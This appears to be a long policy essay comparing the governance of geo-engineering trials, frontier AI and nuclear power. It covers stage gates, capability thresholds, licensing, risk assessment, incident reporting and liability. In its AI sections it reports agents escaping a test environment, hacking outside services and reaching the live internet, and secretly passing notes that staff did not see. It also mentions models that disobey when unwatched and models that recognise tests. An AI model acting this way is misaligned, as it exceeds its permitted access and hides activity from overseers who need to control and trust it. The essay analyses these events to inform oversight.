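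| The team has a way to understand the views of the public and interested groups | Pass pending | Identify those groups, talk to them and make sure they know about the trial |

On 7 September the panel's chair advised EPSRC to postpone the trial until the team had met the last three criteria. A week later the researchers announced the trial at a press conference anyway, with EPSRC's encouragement. EPSRC decided on 23 September to postpone it and announced the delay three days later. Campaign groups had organised a letter against what they called the "Trojan Hose". *Nature* reported the delay as a response to these groups, but Stilgoe found that the research councils had decided before the letter reached them.

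While the team was preparing answers to the difficult questions, it emerged that an inventor named Peter Davidson had applied for a patent on a balloon system for delivering particles. He had applied three days before the workshop at which SPICE won its funding, and the application named two SPICE researchers as co-inventors. Davidson was a mentor at that workshop. He had told the organisers about his earlier work with the engineers and withdrawn from key decisions, and EPSRC found no evidence that anyone had used their position to influence the funding for personal benefit. But the other SPICE researchers had not known about the application, which linked a supposedly harmless balloon directly to geo-engineering.

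The project's leader, the volcanologist Matt Watson, decided in April 2012 not to run the trial. *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering* (Bellamy, 2015) links the decision to the conflict of interest over the patent. Watson also cited the lack of rules for such experiments. One SPICE engineer told Stilgoe that going ahead would have set a precedent with no governance structure to manage it.

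The panel delayed the trial rather than rejecting it, and the extra questions helped to reveal the patent before any balloon flight. The team then changed its agreements so that no member could claim intellectual property from the project. That is a good result for a small amount of extra review. But EPSRC added the gate after awarding the money, and the gate covered only the balloon trial, which accounted for about a tenth of the project's budget. Computer modelling and other work on the same technology continued.

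The panel's criteria also left out whether the trial was worth doing. David Keith, a leading geo-engineering researcher, called the trial misguided because the spraying was already cheap and the real problems were environmental risk and political control. A SPICE engineer disagreed, saying that nobody knew whether a balloon with a hose was physically possible and that it would be better to find out now than in 20 years.

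### Rules for geo-engineering research

A group of British academics had proposed more general rules, the Oxford Principles, in 2009. Under the principles, as Bellamy lists them, governments should regulate geo-engineering as a public good, involve the public in decisions, have researchers publish their plans and results, obtain independent assessments of the effects, and settle governance before anyone uses the technology. The principles don't specify who should judge an experiment or what should happen if it falls short, but SPICE specified both for a single trial.

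Foley and colleagues compared proposals like these with the three activities of anticipatory governance: foresight, engagement and integration. According to a later review, they concluded that all three were superficially present but not fully developed or coordinated. SPICE fits this description because its funder asked for public engagement and reflection on the future only after the engineers had designed the experiment.

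Governments discussed geo-engineering in 2010 at a meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. They invited countries to ensure that no geo-engineering that might affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered. The decision exempts small studies in controlled settings if researchers need specific data and assess the effects beforehand. It is not legally binding, although supporters of a ban call it a "de facto moratorium", and each government decides for itself what counts as small, controlled or adequate.

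The best-known outdoor experiment after SPICE was Harvard's SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. Its scientists, including Keith, planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. These measurements were closer to the environmental questions that Keith had accused SPICE of ignoring. The team planned a first flight in Sweden in 2021 to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in northern Europe, objected, as did Swedish environmental groups. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, pulled out. In March 2024 Harvard announced that the experiment had ended, without the team ever having released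 any particles.

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geo-engineering. Governments that joined would ban outdoor experiments, refuse to fund the technology's development or grant patents on it, and oppose its use by anyone else. Climate modelling could continue. Several hundred academics endorsed the idea, and African governments pushed for a similar commitment at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, without success.

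Private companies have been less hesitant than Harvard. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking scientific review. Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. The company sells "cooling credits" to pay for more releases. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million from investors in October 2025. Public funding has also returned, with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committing about £57 million in 2025 to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments that need an environmental assessment and local consultation first. Tennessee and Florida, by contrast, have banned geo-engineering.

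### Capability thresholds in AI companies

AI companies have set their own conditions for going further. They usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, set in advance, at which a company must have specified safeguards in place or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

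Like the Asilomar rules, this matches precautions to risk, but the timing differs. A biologist in 1976 could choose the right laboratory before making a new organism, because the risk category depended on the planned experiment. An AI company often has to train a model and test it to find out which threshold it has crossed, and by then the dangerous model already exists.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and put extra monitoring on it. After more tests, the company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The rating meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was right to act before the rating was confirmed, because waiting would have meant handling a Critical model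 under weaker rules for more than three weeks.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident as well as a threshold. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about.

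OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the changes the company made. Automated monitors are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller tests.

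Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and, about five days later, paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that in its safety case, the structured argument that the system was safe enough, it had assumed the model could not get online.

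*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also planned to verify that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system to find others. The pause ended on 1 October. The SPICE panel had listed the outstanding work and expected to evaluate it, whereas OpenAI both made the repairs and decided that they were good enough, a judgement it had already got wrong once, in August.

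The company has since built more checks into its ordinary work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone still has to give the order, and recognising a problem may take much longer. The review before staff use fills a gap in rules that apply only when a company sells a model.

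### Amodei's case for pacing, and calls for a halt

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic and its rival OpenAI diverged in August, when Anthropic initially concluded that the safeguards in its own 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

The following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei thought would have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

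Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which is the only step Anthropic has committed to. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

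The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had asked for more in a 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading company stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause then made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

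He is probably right about laboratory research. But a pause in 2023 could also have given people time to train evaluators, write laws and settle who should have access to a company's systems, none of which required a dangerous model to study. The biologists at Asilomar designed their precautions before anything had gone wrong. Political institutions need an early start because they move slowly. Amodei himself, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

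In *Cyber attacks?*, Blanchette and Vaast want companies to use the time for structured thinking about unlikely but severe failures. They argue that agents keep exploiting tests in ways nobody anticipated, so fixing each weakness after it appears will not be enough. Before OpenAI's second escape, for example, a scenario exercise might not have found the gap in the filters, but participants could have considered what would happen if the model got online and the monitors missed it.

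In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no end date.

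### Similar rules for opposite purposes

The Future of Life Institute and OpenAI both want AI development to wait for safety, but their aims differ greatly. Gupta, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory governance of solar geoengineering*, found the same pattern in academic writing on geo-engineering, with four different reasons for governing it: to enable its possible use, to oversee it, to guard against unequal harm, and to restrict it.

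People who want to enable geo-engineering think the future would be more dangerous without it, because the world may fail to cut emissions in time. Those who want to restrict it think the technology itself adds to the danger and distracts from cutting emissions. Others fall in between. Some expect research to happen anyway and want to control it, and some fear that poor countries would suffer most from a technology that rich ones designed. Gupta and colleagues stress that these reasons overlap, and that a code of conduct or a public consultation can serve several of them.

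The table applies the four reasons to a single AI rule, which requires an outside reviewer to examine every large training run before it starts. The AI versions are illustrations.

| Reason to govern | A typical proposal for geo-engineering, from Gupta and colleagues | How the AI rule might work |
|---|---|---|
| Enable | Define limits within which scientists may run field tests | The run goes ahead unless the reviewer objects within 30 days |
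| Oversee | Codes of conduct, transparent research, early warning of problems | The reviewer has full access, publishes the findings and can require changes |
| Guard against unequal harm | Debate in the UN, with poor countries and marginalised groups shaping the research | Hospitals, small firms and poorer countries help to decide which harms the reviewer tests for |
| Restrict | Binding bans on outdoor research and use | The reviewer refuses unless the developer proves that it can control the model under all conditions |

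Any of the four could appear in a law under the title "mandatory safety review". The first would let almost every run proceed, while the last would stop almost all of them because nobody can yet provide that proof. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check what happens when the reviewer is unsure.

Amodei's plan combines the first two reasons. He wants oversight so that companies can keep building AI and people can enjoy its benefits. OpenAI takes a similar position in an October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it supports pacing through joint action by companies and government intervention. The 2025 statement on superintelligence falls under restriction, though the restriction could end if its conditions were met. Guarding against unequal harm gets the least attention in the companies' plans. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people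 use AI, but none of his three steps gives hospitals or poorer countries a role in those decisions.

Coalitions can therefore form easily and break up over the details. Biermann and Gupta worked on the 2020 review and later co-wrote the non-use agreement. Some of their co-authors on the earlier working group's recommendations preferred to organise research, and Gupta and colleagues recall intense debates within that group over what governance was for. Supporters of an AI pause are likely to have the same argument once someone has to write the conditions for ending the pause.

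### Who could enforce each AI proposal

| Proposal | Who judges | What follows a failure | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own thresholds | Its leadership, with internal advice | More safeguards, a delay or a pause | The company's board; in part, California |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists | They report it | Whoever controls the access agreement, unless a law requires access |
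| Shared thresholds for all leading companies | Not settled | Companies hold back until safeguards are adequate | The companies themselves, or a government that backs the agreement |
| Pacing agreed between governments | Not settled | Each government restrains its own companies | National regulators |
| A ban on superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by a method nobody has specified | Development stays illegal | National regulators and courts |

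California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own. This lets a court examine what was previously a voluntary promise. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to this law and the EU's code of practice. But OpenAI notes that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements, and a company can revise its framework if it publishes and explains the change. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model.

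Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, since competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. OpenAI proposed shared thresholds around the start of December. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going on, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is an indirect measure of danger, because later training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or how to pass the check, so an observer could not yet tell whether a company had complied.

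The US government could enforce a pause on American companies but has shown little interest in doing so. In August, lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*. In September, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

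### Whether pauses shift work to less careful developers

If the most careful researchers stop, others may continue. This seems to have happened in geo-engineering. Harvard submitted its plans to an advisory committee and never released any dust, while Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide with no such review. An outside panel can delay a university team because the team depends on public money and its reputation, but it has no comparable power over a start-up with private investors.

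Make Sunsets sells credits and didn't take over Harvard's experiment. It has a different purpose, so it would probably have launched its balloons whether or not Harvard went ahead. The two cases show that voluntary reviews miss some people, but not that the reviews push work towards them.

The worry is more serious for AI because companies are racing to build similar products. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. A company six months ahead of its rivals would give up about 3% of its lead by stopping for six days, roughly the length of OpenAI's second pause. But it would fall behind if it slowed down for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, so his plan needs other companies, and eventually other countries, to join.

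A pause by one company can also reduce danger directly. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so restraining them reduced the danger they posed, whatever other companies did. But a single competitor could defeat a pause meant to prevent superintelligence from arriving anywhere.

### Whether early rules legitimise a technology

Some critics of the Oxford Principles argue that rules for geo-engineering research help to make the research acceptable. Bellamy reports their complaint that the principles implicitly reject the option of not doing the research at all. A stage gate can have the same effect, because once a panel has listed five criteria, a team that meets them can reasonably expect to go ahead. Opponents of SPICE saw the trial as a political signal, and some doubted that anyone would stage such a public experiment to find out that it didn't work.

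Stilgoe answers that leaving experiments without rules lets the first researchers set the precedent, often by accident, and doesn't keep the technology out. The argument over SPICE also made the project's own scientists more doubtful about geo-engineering and led to unplanned restrictions on patents. When researchers used the balloon trial as an example in public workshops, participants expressed what Bellamy calls "reluctant acceptance" and asked for international governance of any further work. The critics have a point, since participants were reluctant but stopped short of rejection.

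A review is less likely to become a formality if it can actually lead to refusal. The panel should be able to recommend ending a line of research, and its members should include people who might want to. The non-use agreement answers this objection most fully because its default is refusal, but it would also block small experiments that might show that the technology is too dangerous to use.

For AI, the objection applies more to particular models than to the technology, which companies were selling long before anyone wrote thresholds for it. In OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" rating requires stronger safeguards, although the word might suggest that a company should stop for good. The company announced Astra's rating together with the safeguards for its release. Customers may take a release as evidence that the model is safe, when it means that the company considered its precautions sufficient.

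### Companies that judge their own gates

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people who can stop a model also benefit if it succeeds, and Anthropic's leaders have the same conflict of interest. In August the two companies made different decisions about pausing, and no outside authority could judge whether either was too cautious or not cautious enough.

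In the companies' defence, they know their systems best and can act within minutes, while a public panel might need weeks. OpenAI's pauses also show that a company will sometimes accept a serious delay, in this case to its largest planned run. But both pauses came after agents had escaped. Stopping after an embarrassing failure is weak evidence that a company would stop because of a worrying test result alone.

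Companies have begun to admit outside assessors. In November OpenAI described its first outside assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study or test AI systems, carry out the assessments in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce had already shown some independence in September, when it reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, a detail OpenAI had not confirmed.

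Assessors inside the company could have checked OpenAI's claim in August that its new controls were adequate. It is hard to know whether they would have found the gap in the filters, but they would at least have had less reason than OpenAI to want training to restart. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes their findings. An AI evaluator who works by agreement with the company can publish a warning, but the company still decides whether to stop.

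## Safety rules borrowed from nuclear power

In the United States, a company may not build a nuclear reactor or load its fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, agrees that the plant will be safe enough. Several researchers want to govern frontier AI in a similar way, and parts of the approach are already in state law.

### Licences and layers of protection

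To get a licence, a company sends the NRC a description of the site, the design and the accidents it has prepared for. The agency's engineers check the calculations and can demand changes. Many new American projects are seeking a permit to build the plant first and a separate licence to run it later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), TerraPower received a permit in March 2026 to build a reactor in Wyoming that uses liquid sodium as its coolant. The company will need a further licence before the reactor can generate electricity.

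In nuclear licensing, the burden of proof lies with the operator. According to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, operators must demonstrate that they will control the risks throughout the plant's life. An operator that can't show this gets no licence, even if nobody has proved that the plant is dangerous.

Radioactive decay keeps nuclear fuel hot after a reactor shuts down, and the fuel can melt if cooling stops. Designers therefore put several barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. Ceramic fuel pellets sit in sealed metal tubes, inside a thick steel vessel, inside a concrete containment building. Spare pumps and generators back up the normal cooling system, and local officials plan evacuations in case everything else fails. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the fuel in one reactor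 melted, but most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building.

These layers work best when they fail independently. If each of three generators fails to start in one emergency out of 100, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if a flood reaches all three, the spare generators add almost no protection. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima in Japan knocked out nearly all the emergency generators within minutes.

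### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often the layers will fail together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the method's two main tools. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether the reactor shuts down, emergency cooling starts and the containment holds. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that doesn't run, and works back to possible causes, such as a power cut, a closed valve or an operator's mistake.

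Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage, then add the results. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to core damage about once in 100,000 years. A full assessment includes thousands of such paths.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The NRC treats this figure as a benchmark and also enforces detailed engineering rules, which a plant must meet whatever its calculated risk.

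Even a low accident risk per reactor adds up across the world's roughly 440 reactors. If each one only just met the benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation, there would be an accident somewhere about every 23 years on average. The accidents would come irregularly, with a 37% chance of none in any given 23-year period and a 26% chance of two or more.

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites the study's upper bound for the worst accident, which was 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. Watt-Logic, an energy consultancy, counts three major accidents in more than 18,500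 reactor-years of commercial operation: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (where three cores melted).

| Rate of core damage | Accidents expected in 18,500 reactor-years | Average gap with 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 study: 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 0.9 | 45 years |
| NRC benchmark: 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 1.9 | 23 years |
| Record, counting accidents | 3 | 14 years |
| Record, counting melted cores | 5 | 8 years |

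The record is worse than the 1975 estimate, but luck could explain some of the difference. Even if the estimate were right for every reactor in the world, there would have been about a 7% chance of three or more accidents by now. The study also examined only two plants, both American, whereas Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that could surge in power as it lost cooling water and had no full containment building. American reactors have had one meltdown on this scale in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.25 expected at the study's rate.

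Analysts can also only add up the accidents they think of. A 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, when a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had rated small leaks and human error as more important than the large pipe breaks that regulators focused on at the time. Analysts had used the method to find a real weakness, even though the overall figure it produced was unreliable.

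Operators have modified their plants after each disaster, so the record of old accidents may overstate today's risk. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) goes much further and argues that reactor safety assessments are fundamentally implausible. Experience can't easily prove these assessments right or wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a design suffers core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, operators would have to run it for about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which would take a fleet of 440 identical reactors about 68 years.

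### Asking AI developers to prove safety

Wasil and colleagues want to place the same burden of proof on companies that build high-risk AI. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that the risks from its work stay below those limits. Their illustrative limits include a one in 100,000 chance of an AI-enabled biological attack or of widespread loss of control, and a one in 1,000 chance of a sudden economic shock.

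Their central reason is that ignorance about a system is itself a source of risk. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Seals on the shuttle's rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that surviving those flights didn't guarantee the next one would be safe. An AI company that has seen its agents misbehave without causing a catastrophe could make the same mistake.

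Developers would have to offer several kinds of evidence. They could test how a model behaves, examine its internal workings and document how they trained it. In one proposed test, a developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which have learned to disobey when they infer that nobody is watching. All of them behave identically in the test, so the developer must identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone. Regulators would also consider the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

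The illustrative limits don't specify a period or say whether they apply to each model or each company, which greatly affects how much total risk they allow. If ten companies each released ten models a year, and every model carried a one in 100,000 risk of a catastrophe, the yearly risk from the industry would be about one in 1,000.

A harder problem is that perhaps nobody can provide the proof. *Taking control* (2023) proposes forbidding AI development above a set amount of compute without affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Enforcing the rule strictly today would therefore amount to banning development above that limit. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but they should defend the rule as one.

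*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical version. It starts with a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then turns that tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A company that can't reach the required safeguard must pause development.

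The risk tolerance and a model's test score together determine the minimum level of safeguards. Because AI companies have few strong safeguards against the most serious risks, Campos and colleagues expect developers will have to control risk mainly by limiting what their models can do. They want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure and still time to build better security.

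They say regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance through a democratic process. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. As of early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

The difficulty is connecting a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, but acknowledge that the link is hard to establish with current methods. A wrong estimate could allow a dangerous model through while making the decision look rigorous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a more modest use of risk estimates, which is to help a company set its capability thresholds. Staff would then act on a model's measured capabilities, without having to calculate the chance of disaster for each model.

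### How models differ from reactors

An engineer can trace a reactor failure through parts with known functions, and records from thousands of similar pumps and valves in other plants show how often they fail. An AI model consists of billions of numbers that its developer didn't choose individually, and no list of parts shows where a deceptive answer might come from.

The nuclear method still suits some AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe nine models of cyberattack risk, each of which breaks an attack into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each step. Criminals have carried out many attacks without AI, which gives researchers a baseline. Researchers have no comparable record for loss of control, and harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a single number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

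A model's abilities can also grow after the assessment, as users connect it to new software or find better ways to instruct it. The same weights can then do things that the testers never saw. By contrast, better instructions would not double the output of TerraPower's reactor, which is designed to produce 345 megawatts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to leave a safety margin for such improvements and for weak tests. That is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

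People also attack AI safeguards on purpose. Suppose a company uses three filters, each of which stops 99% of harmful requests. If their failures were independent, one harmful request in a million would get through. But attackers can try thousands of wordings, and one that gets past all three filters would defeat the whole system, much as the flood disabled the generators. The model itself may also make safety tests less reliable, since Wasil and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

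Nuclear methods are more useful for the equipment around a model than for the model itself. Network filters, access controls and shutdown systems are engineered parts, and a fault tree for "an agent reaches the internet" could list the ways they might fail. The agent that escaped at OpenAI in September 2026 used a gap in these kinds of controls. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes a similar approach, recommending limits on where people use advanced systems, which tools those systems have and what they may do without permission. It argues that no complex technology has met the standard of proving that no unknown failure remains.

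A safety case can bring all this evidence together in one argument, and British nuclear operators must have one to keep their licences. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented safety cases as part of the company's new procedures. The safety case OpenAI had relied on before the September escape shows their main weakness, that a single wrong assumption can undermine the whole argument. A reviewer can at least challenge an assumption that is written down, and in Britain that reviewer works for a regulator that can refuse permission.

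### A single expert regulator

In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) accept that regulators can't check today's AI models against rules the way they check a reactor or an aircraft. A model's behaviour emerges from training, so there is no design specification to compare it with. They still think governments should have an expert agency oversee the AI industry, an arrangement that worked for nuclear power and aviation.

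Their agency would hold consolidated authority, issue licences, require companies to disclose their training data and methods, and be able to intervene quickly. It would contain the risks from today's opaque models while governments supported research into AI that developers could prove safe. But such a proof needs an exact definition of safety. Engineers can define a maximum fuel temperature, but it is much harder to define every request that might help someone build a weapon.

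*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that the United States could take years to create an agency, and that the agency's rule-making would then lag behind improvements in AI. Rules involving military matters or emergencies could skip public comment, which would be quicker but would remove one of the main checks on a new regulator.

The NRC also started with experienced staff. The American government had developed nuclear technology itself, and when the agency opened in 1975 it took over employees of the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the people who know how to build frontier AI work for the companies that an AI agency would have to license. The agency would be weak until it had hired many of them away or trained its own specialists.

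### Reporting incidents and auditing companies

American nuclear operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on how serious it is, and they must report many faults that harm nobody. Ortega cites a Connecticut utility that reported in 2024 that a secondary containment system had been out of service for eight hours. The system limits the release of radioactive material after a meltdown, and the utility had to report the outage even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

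Under Ortega's proposal for AI, a company would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that the model doesn't pose an extreme threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a company has claimed that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure. If staff found such a person using the model to attack an electricity substation, they would have to report it within 24 hours. The government agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order every relevant company to improve its precautions.

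This definition is clever because the company makes many of the hard judgments in advance. Staff don't have to decide during an emergency whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, the test in the OECD's definition of a hazard. But a company could reduce its duty to report by making few or vague claims. Ortega suggests the agency could review each document before release and insist on certain broad claims.

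The proposal also covers only models that the public can use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, so it is unclear whether Ortega's rules would have required a report. He notes that companies could write these documents for internal use too, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require it.

Some reporting duties are now law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers.

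| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules | Nuclear operators | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| Ortega's proposal | Providers of frontier AI | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The state laws are slower than nuclear practice, but their scope is a bigger weakness. Nuclear regulators learn much of what they know from faults that hurt nobody, while most of the incidents on California's list involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. But lawyers could dispute whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face counts, since nobody was hurt.

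Illinois has gone further on inspection. Its law of July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the auditors find will depend on who controls the audits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early AI audits the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. A regulator could instead assign auditors in rotation, pay them from a common fund, and guarantee their right to publish serious criticisms.

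A nuclear operator needs a licence before it can start, but California and New York still don't require a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model. Their laws produce information about AI development instead.

### Liability and insurance

Before 1957, American companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which put a ceiling on liability and required operators to carry insurance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains how the cover works today. The owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge brings the total to just over $16 billion, and Congress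 then decides whether to provide more.

After Three Mile Island, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A much worse accident would exhaust the fund. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and decontamination after Fukushima would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then well over $100 billion. The American liability ceiling would leave taxpayers or victims with most of the cost of an accident on that scale. Critics reasonably call this a subsidy.

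European countries also combine private and public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum for each layer of compensation under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability: €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as AI systems act more independently of their users. He wants the cap set well above what developers could afford themselves, with compulsory insurance to cover it. He doubts that a cap far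 above about $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks they would scale back their activity instead.

Compulsory insurance would also correct a market bias. The companies that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay now for a loss that might come later.

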